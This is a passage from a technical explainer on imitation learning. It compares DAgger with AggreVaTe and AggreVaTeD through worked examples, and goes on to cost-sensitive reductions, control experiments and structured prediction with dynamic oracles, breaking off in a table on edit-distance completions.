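The cliff can also cause trouble when DAgger chooses which policy to return. DAgger returns the policy that does best in validation, and Ross and colleagues' theorem covers choosing the one that disagrees least with the expert on the states it visits itself. If the policy that always goes straight was the starting policy, it is one of the candidates. That rule would select it, with 10% disagreement against 20%, even if training had since produced a policy that stays on the road. Where the task cost can be measured, it is a better criterion for this choice.

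The cliff argument therefore shows that minimizing disagreement with the expert on the learner's own states is a poor goal and a poor way to select a policy, but not that DAgger's training will steer a capable learner over the edge. Ross and Bagnell also argue more generally that a method that optimizes only for agreement may make poor trade-offs between unavoidable mistakes, as happens at the fork in the path.

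### Conditions for divergence

A policy with less disagreement can have a higher task cost only if the learner disagrees with the expert somewhere and its disagreements differ in cost. Both conditions follow from the lemma. If the learner never disagrees on the states it visits, every term is zero. If every disagreement has the same excess cost c, the gap is exactly cTε, so ranking policies by disagreement is the same as ranking them by cost. The handwriting task comes close to this second case.

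Some research benchmarks barely meet the first condition. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) found in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that plain behaviour cloning solves the benchmarks then common in the field, provided the policy class contains the expert. Such benchmarks are a poor test of the value of weighting mistakes by cost, because a well-trained learner makes so few mistakes on them.

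In real systems, the learner is often unable to match its expert, and *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons. A self-driving car may fail to recognise a hand gesture that a human driver understands. A humanoid robot has different joints and proportions from the person it copies, and even two robots of the same model differ through wear and manufacturing faults. Better algorithms and more computation do not remove this kind of error. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues argue that, since the learner has to make some mistakes, it needs to interact with its environment to find out which ones do the most harm to its performance.

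Several studies of driving and robotics have found that agreement is a poor guide to performance. Driving researchers often use an *open-loop* test, which scores a planned path by its distance from the path a human took in a recording. In a *closed-loop* test, the policy controls a simulated car. In *Lao Siji* (2026), a policy trained for longer on recordings stayed closer to the human paths than any other policy in its group, but it also added the most scenes in which the car scored zero through its own fault. Its average closed-loop score did not clearly change. For robots, *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that the saved version of a policy with the lowest validation loss could perform 50 to 100% worse than the best version.

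These results are only partial evidence that unequal costs are the cause. As *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out, open-loop tests use the expert's states while closed-loop tests use the learner's, so the two would differ even if every mistake cost the same. A more direct check is to keep the recorded states and change only how much each error counts. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* mentions one such check, in which counting errors only in the parts of a demonstration that are critical to the task brought the measure closer to actual success.

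*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) notes that distance from the human path has no reliable correlation with closed-loop scores. An open-loop score that accounts for progress and collisions had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop scores. That figure is based on only eight driving methods, and some of them changed places in the ranking. Still, it suggests that a test on recordings can be useful if it scores the consequences of an action rather than its distance from the human's.

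### When several actions are equally good

Disagreement with the expert can also make a learner look worse than it is. If two actions lead to equally good results, the expert still has to choose one, and the loss counts the other as an error. *GUI-Libra* (2026) illustrates this with a program that operates a computer through its graphical interface. In one state, the program can take the demonstrated action, another that works just as well, or a wrong one. Suppose one policy splits its choices equally between the two good actions, while a second picks the demonstrated action 70% of the time and the wrong one 30%. The second policy matches the demonstration more often, 70% of the time versus 50%, even though the first never picks the wrong action.

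One remedy is to list several valid actions for each step, as researchers did by hand for the offline benchmark in *OpenCUA* (2025), which also concerns programs that operate computers. Programs that score higher on this benchmark tend to succeed more often on real tasks, at least when they have at most 15 steps, but we can't tell from this correlation alone how much the extra answers contributed. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (2026) applies the idea to complete responses. A learner's response can differ from the demonstrated one and still succeed if it earns enough reward.

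When actions are numbers, training a learner to match the expert can make it fail at the task, which is worse than scoring it unfairly. Swamy and colleagues simulated a drone flying through a forest, with an expert that sometimes passed a tree on the left and sometimes on the right. If these actions are −1 and +1 and the expert uses each half the time, always going left or always going right has an average squared loss of 2, while flying straight ahead has an average loss of 1. The learner that minimises the loss therefore hits the tree. DAgger's extra labels did not help, because it was still matching the average action. A variant whose loss credited swerving away from the tree in either direction got through the forest.

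Parsing research has a more systematic solution. A *parser* builds a tree of a sentence's grammatical structure through a series of small actions. *Yara Parser* (2015) explains that different series can produce the same tree. A *static oracle* uses a fixed rule to pick one series as correct, so training penalises the others. A *dynamic oracle* can identify the correct actions from any state, including one that follows a mistake. *Training with Exploration Improves a Greedy Stack-LSTM Parser* (2016) defines an action as correct if the best tree reachable after it is no worse than the best tree reachable before it. If the cost is the number of errors in the finished tree, and the expert always reaches the best tree it can, these are exactly the actions with an excess cost of zero. Computing them for every state the parser reaches in training makes training several times slower.

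## Training on the expert's cost-to-go

AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate) keeps DAgger's loop of running the learner, adding data and retraining. It records the cost of taking a trial action and then letting the expert finish the run, instead of an action label. The training loss then matches the performance difference lemma, because it sums the excess costs of the learner's actions in the states the learner reaches.

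### The AggreVaTe procedure

Ross and Bagnell give the procedure in a form that comes to eight steps:

1. Start with an empty data set D and any policy π̂₁ in the class.
2. In round i, form the roll-in policy πᵢ = βᵢπ* + (1−βᵢ)π̂ᵢ, as in DAgger.
3. Pick a step t from 1 to T at random and run πᵢ from the start through step t−1.
4. In the state s reached at step t, take a trial action a.
5. Let the expert act from step t+1 to the end, and add up the costs from step t onwards. The total, Q̂, is one sample of Q*(s,a).
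6. Add the example (s, t, a, Q̂) to D, and repeat steps 3 to 6 until the round has m examples.
7. Train π̂ᵢ₊₁ on the whole of D to choose actions with a low cost-to-go, then go back to step 2.
8. After N rounds, return whichever π̂ᵢ does best in validation.

By default, β₁ is 1 and every later βᵢ is 0, so the expert rolls in during the first round and the learner during all later rounds.

Suppose the cloned learner is driving the car by the ditch, and in one run the random step is 5, when the car is at the edge. The trial action is "straight", so the car slides into the ditch. The expert cannot get it out, and the new example is (edge, 5, straight, 5). Trying "left" instead gives (edge, 5, left, 0). In the centre, every action has a cost-to-go of 0, and in the ditch, all actions have the same cost-to-go at any given step. Therefore, only the examples from the edge affect which action the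 next policy prefers, whereas in DAgger's disagreement loss the ditch counted about four times as much as the edge.

The example includes the step because the cost-to-go depends on how much of the run is left. The step is chosen at random so that trials cover the whole run and sample states in proportion to the time the learner spends in them. Each run yields only one example because the expert takes control after the trial, so the later states no longer come from the learner's own behavior. An example therefore takes far more work to collect than one of DAgger's labels.

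AggreVaTe also succeeds in the cliff example where DAgger got stuck. The learner had to use one action everywhere, and the starting policy drove straight off the road at step 1. If that policy does the roll-in, one trial in ten takes place at step 1, where steering left has a cost-to-go of 0 and going straight has a cost-to-go of 9. The other nine take place at the foot of the cliff, where both actions have the same cost-to-go. Always steering left has the lower total, so the next policy stays on the road.

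### Choosing a trial action and measuring its cost

If the trial action were always the learner's own choice, D would contain no costs for the alternatives. Ross and Bagnell's default is to pick among all actions with equal probability, which they describe as simple and effective but inefficient. This method spends as many trials on a clearly bad action as on one close to the best. They suggest borrowing from research on *contextual bandits*, problems in which a program sees a situation, picks an action and learns only that action's cost. Bandit algorithms choose their trials more carefully. Most also try to keep the cost of the trials low, which is unnecessary here because only the final policy matters.

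A simulator that can return to a saved state makes it possible to try every action from that state. In this *full-information* setting, each example contains a cost for every action. The costs are easier to compare because all the actions start from the same state, but each example takes one roll-out per action. A simulator can also repeat the same trial to average the results, but for a fixed number of roll-outs, it is usually better to sample more states. Repeating a trial only reduces the randomness in one cost estimate, while new states also show how costs vary between states.

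Some experts need no roll-out. The program in the handwriting task, for example, can list the excess cost of all 26 letters at once. An expert trained by reinforcement learning may already have a *value network*, a neural network that predicts future cost. Ross and Bagnell argue that even a crude estimate, such as a very high cost for driving off a cliff, may improve the learned policy.

### Cost-sensitive classification

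Step 7 is a problem of *cost-sensitive classification*. In ordinary classification, each example has one correct label and every other label is equally wrong. In the cost-sensitive version, each example has its own cost for each label, and the goal is to find the policy with the lowest total:

minimise over π in Π: Q̂₁(π(s₁)) + Q̂₂(π(s₂)) + … + Q̂ₘ(π(sₘ))

Ordinary classification is the special case in which the correct label costs 0 and the others cost 1.

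This sum is hard to minimise directly because it changes in jumps. A slight change to a policy's parameters usually changes none of its choices, but occasionally changes one. With a small, finite set of policies, one can keep a score for each. For larger classes, Ross and Bagnell recommend a *reduction*, which turns the problem into one that standard software can solve. The simplest is a reduction to regression, which trains a model Q̂(s,t,a) to predict the recorded costs with the lowest squared error. The policy then picks the action with the lowest predicted cost. Regression works even when each example has the cost of only one action, because each recorded cost is a separate prediction target.

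The example of the delivery robot that cannot tell whether the gate is locked shows what this changes. Suppose the robot goes left at the fork in 500 trials and right in another 500, and the expert finishes each trip. The table counts only the minutes beyond the expert's own time.

| Trial action | Gate locked | Gate open | Mean extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 200 trials, 0 minutes each | 300 trials, 0.1 minutes each | 0.06 minutes |
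| Right | 200 trials, 9 minutes each | 300 trials, 0 minutes each | 3.6 minutes |

Since the fork looks the same every time, the model can predict only one number per action. The mean minimizes squared error, so the model predicts 0.06 for left and 3.6 for right. The robot therefore goes left, whereas training on DAgger's labels would have made it go right.

Averaging the expert's actions sent the drone in the forest into a tree, but averaging costs does no harm. A cost model averages the costs of each action separately, so it would predict a low cost for swerving either way and a high cost for flying straight.

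Any method that samples costs can miss those that are rare but serious. If the gate is locked on 40% of visits, the chance that it is open in all ten trials of the right-hand path is only 0.6%. If it were locked on only 2% of visits, going left would still be better, at a cost of 0.098 minutes against 0.18 for going right. But the chance that the gate was open in all ten trials would be 82%, and the estimated cost of going right would then be zero.

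*Importance weighting* is an alternative to regression that fills in the missing costs. If the robot tries each direction half the time, one doubles the cost of the action it tried and enters 0 for the other. A nine-minute delay on the right becomes 18 for right and 0 for left. Any single entry is wrong, but the entries for right still average 3.6. The completed list works with software that expects a cost for every action, although the doubled entries are noisier.

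A reduction can also create a problem harder than the original. *Learning Reductions that Really Work* (Beygelzimer, Daumé and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with three classes and a single input, which is 1, 2 or 3 depending on the class. *One-against-all*, which trains one yes-or-no classifier for each class, does poorly here because a linear classifier cannot separate the middle class from the other two. Classifiers that compare two classes at a time avoid this problem. The same can happen with costs. In the ditch, the cost-to-go falls as fewer steps remain, and a simple model may use up its flexibility on predicting that decline, which is irrelevant to what the car should do.

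### The guarantee and its proof

Ross and Bagnell prove that the best policy from N rounds satisfies

J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + T(ε_class + ε_regret) + a term that vanishes as N grows

The first error, ε_class, measures the limits of the policy class. It is the lowest average cost-to-go that a single policy in Π can achieve over the states from all N rounds, minus the average from taking the lowest-cost action in each state. The second, ε_regret, is the online learner's regret per round, which goes to 0 for a no-regret learner. The last term accounts for the rounds in which the expert did some of the roll-in. Under the default schedule it is at most 2TQ_max/N, where Q_max is the largest cost-to-go. For the car, with T = 10 and Q_max = 8, this limit is 160/N, which falls to 1 after 160 rounds.

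The proof begins with the performance difference lemma. For each policy π̂ᵢ, the gap J(π̂ᵢ) − J(π*) is T times its average excess cost on its own states. The training data come from πᵢ, which may include the expert, and replacing π̂ᵢ's states with πᵢ's produces the vanishing term. The proof then averages the gaps over all N policies. By the definition of regret, the policies' average cost-to-go is at most ε_regret above that of the best fixed policy in Π. That policy's average is ε_class above that of the actions with the lowest cost-to-go, and the expert cannot do better than those actions. The average gap is therefore at most T(ε_class + ε_regret) plus the vanishing term, and at least one policy has a gap no larger than the average.

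At the fork, T is 1 and always going left is the best policy the robot can represent. The lowest-cost action has no excess cost whether the gate is locked or open, so ε_class is 0.06 and the bound on long-run delay is 0.06 minutes. DAgger's bound, uTε_N, is 9 × 1 × 0.4 = 3.6 minutes. Both bounds are exact here.

The theorem assumes that the learner can achieve low regret. As with DAgger, follow-the-leader achieves low regret when the loss is strongly convex, and *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (Cheng and Boots, 2018) gives two cases where it is. Both require a linear policy and a single-step cost that is strongly convex in the action. The first also requires the expert's expected future cost to be the same in every state, while the second requires time to be continuous and the action to enter the equations of motion linearly. These conditions are narrow, but Cheng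 and Boots note that AggreVaTe has worked well on tasks where nobody can verify them.

### Regret guarantees and error guarantees

Ross and Bagnell call their result a *regret reduction* and DAgger's an *error reduction*. An error reduction guarantees that a small error on the training problem means a small error on the task. This guarantee is weak when the training problem is noisy, because the error then cannot be small. Beygelzimer and colleagues illustrate this with one-against-all. With ten classes and a yes-or-no error rate of ε, the error rate on the original problem is at most 9ε. If noise keeps every yes-or-no classifier at an error rate of 20%, the bound is 180%, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 100%.

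A regret reduction counts only the loss in excess of the best possible predictor's. At the fork, any policy that ignores the gate disagrees with the expert on at least 40% of visits, and DAgger's bound multiplies that entire disagreement rate by the worst excess cost. AggreVaTe's bound includes only the delay the chosen action causes.

Ross and Bagnell point out that "regret" has two meanings here. ε_regret is measured against the best fixed policy in the class on the states that came up, while the regret in "regret reduction" is measured against the best predictor, whether or not it is in the class. ε_class is a regret in this second sense.

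### What regression adds to the bound

When the learner trains by regression, the errors in the guarantee become squared errors in predicting costs:

J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + 2√|A| · T · √(ε̂_class + ε̂_regret + sampling error) + the vanishing term

|A| is the number of actions, and the result assumes that trials choose among them uniformly. ε̂_class is now the excess squared error of the best model in the class over the best possible predictor, on the collected data. The unpredictable part of each roll-out, such as whether the gate happened to be locked, therefore does not count against the model.

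The square root comes from converting an error in predicted costs into a wrong choice. For the robot to go right, the model must predict a cost for right that is no higher than its prediction for left. The true means differ by 3.54 minutes, so the errors in the two predictions must add up to at least 3.54. The smallest squared error that allows this splits the difference, predicting 1.83 for both. Each prediction is then off by 1.77, and the mean squared error is about 3.13. In general, if a wrong choice costs Δ, the model must be off by at least Δ/2 on two actions, which gives a mean squared error over all actions of

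2 × (Δ/2)² / |A| = Δ² / (2|A|)

A model with mean squared error e can choose actions that cost up to √(2|A|e). Beygelzimer and colleagues derive this bound for ordinary classification and show that it is tight. Ross and Bagnell's constant is slightly larger because they assume that both errors could be as large as the largest error on any action.

The more actions there are, the less an error on two of them raises a uniform average. If the robot had 26 paths and the model predicted all but two perfectly, a mean squared error of 0.24 would be enough to cause the same 3.54-minute mistake.

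Convergence can also be slow. The sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, and the bound takes the square root of that error, so halving this part of the bound takes 16 times as many examples. Ross and Bagnell mention other reductions that avoid the extra square root. *Error-Correcting Tournaments* (2009) describes one that arranges the actions in a knockout tournament, with a yes-or-no classifier deciding each match. Training on one example takes |A| − 1 matches, or 25 for the letters of the alphabet. Choosing a letter afterwards takes about five, because the program follows only one path through the tournament tree.

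Regression nevertheless has an advantage over yes-or-no classification. In an example from Beygelzimer and colleagues, three classes can have probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. One-against-all classification uses a separate yes-or-no prediction for each class. The best prediction is "no" for all three, so the class must be chosen at random, which is wrong two times in three. A regression model that predicts the probabilities picks the first class and is wrong 60% of the time, the lowest possible error rate. They also found that the regression version did better than the yes-or-no version on images of handwritten digits, across a range of training-set sizes.

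### Doing better than the expert

An expert's costs can reveal its mistakes. Suppose the expert is a delivery program that always turns right at a certain junction and arrives 30 minutes later, although turning left would take 28. DAgger only ever receives the label "right" there, so its learner turns right too. AggreVaTe's trials record 28 minutes for left and 30 for right, so its learner turns left and arrives two minutes sooner than the expert.

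In the lemma, turning left has an excess cost of −2, and a negative total means the learner's task cost is lower than the expert's. Cheng and Boots therefore measure ε_class against the expert's own action instead of the lowest-cost one, so that it can be negative. They describe AggreVaTe as one approximate step of *policy iteration*, a standard reinforcement learning method. Each step computes the current policy's cost-to-go, then switches to the lowest-cost action in every state. The starting policy can be any policy, even a poor one.

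One step of training improves only the choices that lower the cost when the expert finishes the run. Suppose a shortcut requires two turns that the expert never makes. The trip would take 20 minutes with both turns, but when the learner tries the first turn, the expert takes over, turns round and arrives after 35 minutes. That is slower than the expert's usual route, so the learner doesn't learn to take the shortcut.

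DAgger fits the same scheme if each step's cost is defined as the distance between the learner's action and the expert's. The expert's task cost is then 0, and an action's excess cost is its distance from the expert's action at that step. Cheng and Boots point out that ε_class can therefore never be negative, so nothing in DAgger's loss favours a policy that is better than the expert.

### When the last policy is worse than the first

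Many users skip the final validation and keep the last policy because it has trained on the most data. Cheng and Boots use a two-step task to show that this can fail badly.

The system starts at 0, and the first action, x, moves it to 10x. The cost is the squared difference between the second action and the system's position. The policy must use the same number x for both actions, so its task cost is (10x − x)² = 81x², and the best choice is x = 0. The expert always chooses an action equal to the system's current position, so its cost is zero from every position.

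Suppose AggreVaTe starts at x = 1. Any first action seems harmless, because the expert would match the resulting position. At the second step the system is at 10, where the cheapest action is 10, so the next policy is x = 10. That policy moves the system to 100, and the best fit to 10 and 100 is x = 55. This moves the system to 550, and the best fit to all three positions is x = 220. In three updates, the task cost has risen from 81 to nearly four million. No single x fits positions as different as 10, 100 and 550, so ε_class is very large and the theorem still holds.

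If the first action moved the system to 0.5x instead, the sequence would be 1, 0.5, 0.375, 0.3125, shrinking towards 0. Cheng and Boots prove that the policies converge if a stability constant θ is below 1. θ measures how strongly a change in policy shifts the training loss, through the states the learner visits, relative to how sharply that loss curves. In this task, θ equals the multiplier on x.

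One remedy is to let the expert take a fixed share of the roll-in actions throughout training, but this adds a constant to the error. Cheng and Boots prefer to also train the learner on examples from the expert's runs. In the two-step task, those runs stay at 0, where the right action is 0. If these examples have λ times the weight of the learner's, each new x is divided by 1 + λ, so the sequence converges for any λ above 9. That weight is large, but the task is an extreme example.

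### AggreVaTeD

Retraining on all of D after every round becomes slow for a large neural network. Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues (2017), in *Deeply AggreVaTeD*, instead adjust the network a little after each round, using only the latest runs. Their method, AggreVaTeD, is a differentiable version of AggreVaTe. The network, with parameters θ, outputs a probability π_θ(a|s) for each action, and the loss is the expected cost-to-go of its choices in the states it visits. With a finite set of actions, the gradient is

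∇ℓ(θ) = the average over visited states of Σₐ ∇π_θ(a|s) Q*(s,a)

A step against this gradient makes cheap actions more likely and expensive ones less so.

With continuous actions, such as the torque on a robot's joint, nobody can add up the costs of every possible action. Sun and colleagues then use only the actions the policy takes:

∇ℓ(θ) = the average over visited states and actions taken of ∇ ln π_θ(a|s) Q*(s,a)

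This is almost the formula of REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method, except that AggreVaTeD multiplies by the cost the expert would incur from that point instead of the cost the learner went on to incur.

Estimates of the second formula are noisy. Suppose the robot at the fork goes left with probability 0.5, and the expert needs 30 minutes from there. Trials to the left take 30.06 minutes on average and trials to the right 33.6. Each trial gives a sample of the gradient with respect to the score that the network converts into a probability, and these samples average +15.03 after a left turn and −16.8 after a right turn. The true gradient is the average of the two, −0.885, which is so small relative to the samples that estimating it takes many of them. Subtracting the expert's 30 minutes from each cost changes the two figures to 0.03 and −1.8, which have the same average, and the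 samples vary far less. Any such *baseline* leaves the gradient correct on average as long as it depends only on the state. Sun and colleagues use a linear function of the state, fitted to the expert's roll-outs.

Another weakness of the ordinary gradient is that it shrinks when the policy strongly favours one direction. At the fork, its size is 3.54 × p(1−p), where p is the probability of going left. That is 0.885 when p is 0.5 but only 0.035 when p is 0.01, so a robot that starts out almost always going right learns very slowly. The *natural gradient* corrects for how much a change in the parameters alters the policy's behaviour. Here, that means dividing the ordinary gradient by p(1−p), which gives 3.54 in both cases.

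For a network, this correction is a matrix, the *Fisher information matrix*, with one row and one column per parameter. For a network with 10,000 parameters, the matrix would have 100 million entries. Sun and colleagues avoid building it by storing one column of 10,000 numbers per run, or 500,000 numbers for 50 runs, and solving for the update with an iterative method. They also size each step so that the policy's behaviour changes by about the same amount every time.

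In simple tasks with a separate probability for every state and action, the natural gradient closely resembles *weighted majority*, a no-regret algorithm that multiplies each action's probability by a factor that falls exponentially with the action's cost. At the fork the two are identical, and with a step size of 1, both raise the probability of going left from 50% to about 97% in one update. AggreVaTe's guarantee applies to weighted majority, but neither it nor DAgger's applies to a deep network.

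### Learning from an expert compared with trial and error

Sun and colleagues also ask how much a cost-to-go speeds up learning. Their example is a binary tree in which the learner goes left or right at each level and incurs a cost at the bottom. A tree with ten levels has 512 end points. A reinforcement learner has to sample them, because the cost at one end point gives no information about the others. If an optimal expert gives the exact cost-to-go of both actions at every point the learner passes, the answer at the top rules out half the tree. Each further run settles at least one more turn, so AggreVaTe finds the best path in at most nine runs.

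In general, any reinforcement learner's total excess cost over N runs on such a tree must grow at least in proportion to √(SN), where S is the number of states. AggreVaTe's grows only with the logarithm of S. With noisy roll-outs in place of exact answers, one bad sample is no longer enough to justify discarding half the tree, and AggreVaTe's excess cost also grows with √N, but it still depends on S only through logarithms. The example favors imitation, since an optimal expert that knows its exact cost-to-go has already solved the problem.

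### The control experiments

Sun and colleagues tested AggreVaTeD on four simulated control tasks. In CartPole, the policy balances a pole on a cart, and in Acrobot it swings up a two-link pendulum. Walker is a two-legged robot and Hopper a one-legged one. Each round consisted of 50 runs. They plot 20 rounds for CartPole and standard Acrobot, 50 for a version of Acrobot in which the learner sees only part of the state, and 100 for Walker and Hopper.

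For CartPole and Acrobot, the cost-to-go came from the value network of a DQN that had already learned the task by reinforcement learning. For Walker and Hopper, it came from roll-outs of a policy trained by TRPO, another reinforcement learning method. The learner's network had the same structure as the TRPO expert's and started from behaviour cloning on 50 expert runs.

| Task | Source of the cost-to-go | Best learned policy compared with the expert |
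|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Value network | 25% better |
| Acrobot | Value network | 5.8% better |
| Acrobot, partly observed | Value network | 92% of the expert's performance |
| Walker | Roll-outs | 13.7% better |
| Hopper | Roll-outs | 97% of the expert's performance |

The CartPole and standard Acrobot figures are for the natural gradient. The two baselines, REINFORCE and a truncated natural policy gradient, learn from the learner's own rewards and improved much more slowly. On Acrobot, a new policy hardly ever succeeds within the 200 steps of a run, so its rewards contain almost no information, and the baselines failed to improve at all in 6 of 10 attempts. The expert can succeed from the states the learner reaches, so AggreVaTeD had a useful signal from the start. On the partly observed version, the learner used a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of past observations, and the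 baselines made no progress.

The Walker result depended on how carefully the costs were estimated. In an earlier version of the paper, Sun and colleagues used a single roll-out for each cost and no baseline, and the learner beat the expert by 5.4% rather than 13.7%. Both figures are averages over only five attempts, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

The scores are for the best policy found so far, which favours lucky rounds, so they may overstate the gains over the expert. On CartPole, policy iteration may not explain the 25% gain at all. A DQN normally picks the action that its own value network rates best, so a learner that perfectly minimised that network's cost would reproduce the expert. The gain would then have to come from something else, such as the smaller network's smoother behaviour or the choice of the best round. On Walker, the costs came from the expert's actual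 runs, so a real policy improvement step is more plausible.

The comparison of learning speeds leaves out the time spent training the experts with reinforcement learning. This is fair when a good expert already exists, such as a slow planning program. The control experiments also had no DAgger baseline and used behaviour cloning only as a starting point for the two robots. They show that an expert's cost-to-go is much more informative than a beginner's own rewards, but they do not measure how much the cost-to-go adds to the expert's action labels.

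## Structured prediction scored on the whole output

In the handwriting task, the expert could list the cost of every letter without a roll-out because it knew the correct spelling. Many other language tasks also come with correct answers, and Ross and Bagnell note that the effort of collecting AggreVaTe's examples matters much less for them. These are *structured prediction* tasks, in which the output has many parts that depend on one another, such as the words of a translation or the links in a sentence's grammatical tree.

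### Building an output one action at a time

Daumé, Langford and Marcu (2009), in *Search-based Structured Prediction*, treat structured prediction as a search through partial outputs. A state is the input together with the parts chosen so far, and an action adds the next part. An action might be one tag when labeling the words of a sentence as nouns, verbs and so on, or one word when translating, where a special action ends the sentence. The cost is usually computed only at the end, by comparing the finished output with the correct one. For a measure such as F1, where higher is better, the cost is 1 minus the score.

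The expert is a program that has the correct answer. In any state, it takes the first step towards the best output that is still possible. Its cost-to-go is therefore

Q*(s,a) = the lowest final cost of any complete output that begins with the parts chosen so far, followed by a

This expert exists only in training, since nobody has the correct answers for new inputs.

The effect of a single action is easy to test because a partial output can easily be saved and restored. *Learning to Search for Dependencies* (Chang, He and colleagues, 2015) uses a software library that automates such tests. The developer writes ordinary code that builds an output, along with an expert and a final cost. The library runs the code many times, changes one action, lets a roll-out policy finish, and compares the final costs. A complete parser took about 300 lines of code.

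Other approaches give every possible output a score and search for the highest. That search is fast only if the score depends on a few neighbouring parts of the output at a time. The expert's search uses the correct answer instead of the learner's scores, so it can stay easy even when finding the highest-scoring output is intractable. Daumé and colleagues prove that on some problems the expert can choose each action in constant time, while the search needed to train a max-margin Markov network, then a leading alternative, is NP-hard.

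### Hamming loss

The simplest whole-output cost is *Hamming loss*, the number of wrong labels. Suppose a program has tagged three words of a five-word sentence and got two of them wrong. It tags the fourth word, and then the expert tags the fifth correctly. The final cost is 2 if the program's fourth tag is right and 3 if it is wrong. The earlier mistakes add 2 to both totals, so the excess cost of a tag is 0 or 1 whatever happened before, as in the handwriting task.

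AggreVaTe's cost-sensitive problem is then ordinary classification, and copying labels is the same as minimising cost-to-go.

Most neural networks that produce text learn by *maximum likelihood*. At each step, the network receives the correct text so far, and training raises the probability of the correct next *token*, a word or piece of a word. This is behaviour cloning. Leblond, Alayrac and colleagues (2017), in *SEARNN*, train such networks on costs instead. They point out that one version of their method is identical to maximum likelihood when the expert does both the roll-in and the roll-out and copying the correct answer is always optimal, as it is under Hamming loss.

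With other scores, the cost of a mistake depends on the labels before it. For example, if only a perfect output counts, the first wrong label has an excess cost of 1 and every later one has an excess cost of 0, because the output is already wrong.

### F1 and earlier mistakes

*Named entity recognition* is the task of finding the names of people, places and organisations in a text. Most words are not part of a name, so a program can achieve a low Hamming loss by marking nothing. Take 100 words that include five one-word names. A program that marks nothing has five wrong labels. A program that finds three of the names but also marks four other words has six. F1 reverses the order:

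F1 = 2 × correctly marked names / (true names + marked names)

The first program scores 0 and the second scores 2 × 3 / (5 + 7) = 0.5. Daumé and colleagues add that giving some labels more weight in the Hamming loss cannot fully solve the problem.

F1 does not split into separate costs for each word, and this changes which action is best. Suppose a sentence contains one name early on, and its last word has a 0.4 probability of also being a name. The program has to decide whether to mark the last word as a name.

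| | Expected F1 if it marks the last word | Expected F1 if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| It found the earlier name | 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.67 = 0.80 | 0.4 × 0.67 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.87 |
| It missed the earlier name and has marked nothing | 0.4 × 0.67 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.27 | 0 |

If the program found the earlier name, it should leave the last word unmarked. If it missed the earlier name, it should mark the last word, because its F1 is otherwise 0 and a wrong mark cannot lower it. In both cases 60% of the labels for the last word are "not a name", so a program that copies the majority label never marks it. A program trained on costs can learn to make both choices, provided its input includes what it has already marked.

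Published F1 scores usually pool the counts from a whole test set, so a single earlier mistake barely affects the score. The majority label can still be the wrong choice. An extra mark that is correct with probability p adds an average of 2p to the numerator of F1 and 1 to the denominator, so it raises the score whenever p is more than half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.7, the program should mark any word with more than a 35% chance of being a name.

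The expert's costs under F1 are easy to calculate by adding the number of names the program has already marked correctly to the number it could still find, then putting the total into the formula. Suppose a sentence has three names. If the program has found the first, missing the second lowers the best possible F1 from 1 to 0.8. If it has missed the first, missing the second lowers the best possible F1 from 0.8 to 0.5. The same mistake has an excess cost of 0.2 in one state and 0.3 in the other.

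### When the correct output is out of reach

After a mistake, the recorded label may no longer be the right action. Daumé and colleagues use a sentence containing the name "Juan Carlos Rodríguez Ibarra", and a program gets credit only for marking all four words as one name. If it has left "Juan" unmarked, it can no longer get that credit, and marking the other three words would count as a wrong name. The expert therefore leaves them unmarked, although the recorded label for each is "inside a person's name".

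Parsing has more complicated cases. A dependency parser links each word of a sentence to its *head*, the word it depends on grammatically. In "He wrote her a letter.", the head of "a" is "letter", while "He", "her", "letter" and the full stop all have "wrote" as their head. An *arc-eager* parser reads from left to right and keeps the words it may still need on a stack. It can link only the word on top of the stack and the next unread word, using four actions:

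- *Shift* puts the next word on the stack without linking it.
- *Right-arc* makes the top word the head of the next word, then puts the next word on the stack.
- *Left-arc* makes the next word the head of the top word, then removes the top word.
- *Reduce* removes the top word, once it has a head.

*A Dynamic Oracle for Arc-Eager Dependency Parsing* (Goldberg and Nivre, 2012) gives an example in which the parser shifts "her" instead of linking it to "wrote". Both words are then on the stack, where the parser can no longer link them. A static oracle, which assumes no earlier mistakes, then shifts "letter" and the full stop too. Because "her" is above "wrote" on the stack, neither "letter" nor the full stop can be linked to its head, and the finished tree lacks three correct links.

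The best continuation is to make "letter" the head of "her". That link is wrong, but it takes "her" off the stack and uncovers "wrote", which can then become the head of "letter" and of the full stop. The finished tree lacks only the link that was already lost, so adding the wrong link has an excess cost of 0. Each of the static oracle's last two shifts has an excess cost of 1.

Goldberg and Nivre's dynamic oracle computes these costs without a search. In an arc-eager parser, if each remaining correct link is still possible on its own, they are all possible together, so the excess cost of an action is the number of correct links it rules out. For example, shifting a word rules out every link between that word and the words already on the stack.

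Training with this oracle, partly on states that followed the parser's own mistakes, raised accuracy by more than 1.2 percentage points on average and by almost 3 on some data sets. Accuracy is the share of words with the right head and type of link. The gain combines the effects of training on the new states and of accepting every correct series of actions rather than just one. The oracle indicates only whether an action's excess cost is zero, so the training was in effect DAgger with better labels and did not distinguish between losing one link and losing three.

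A year later, *Training Deterministic Parsers with Non-Deterministic Oracles* (Goldberg and Nivre, 2013) extended the method to other parsers in which links can be checked one at a time. The widely used arc-standard parser does not have this property, so *A tabular method for dynamic oracles in transition-based parsing* (Goldberg, Sartorio and Satta, 2014) introduced a separate method for it. *Training with Exploration Improves a Greedy Stack-LSTM Parser* applied the same kind of training to a neural network.

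### Optimal completions under edit distance

Speech recognition has an equally exact expert. Its usual score is based on *edit distance*, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. *Optimal Completion Distillation for Sequence Learning* (Sabour, Chan and Norouzi, 2018) shows how to find, for any partial transcript, the next letters that keep the final edit distance as low as possible. In the paper's example, the correct word is "Sunday" and the model writes "Satrapy".

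| Written so far | Lowest edit distance still possible | Best next letters |
|---|---|---|
| S | 0 | U |
| SA | 1 | U or N |
| SAT | 2 | U, N or D |
| SATR | 3 | U, N, D or A |
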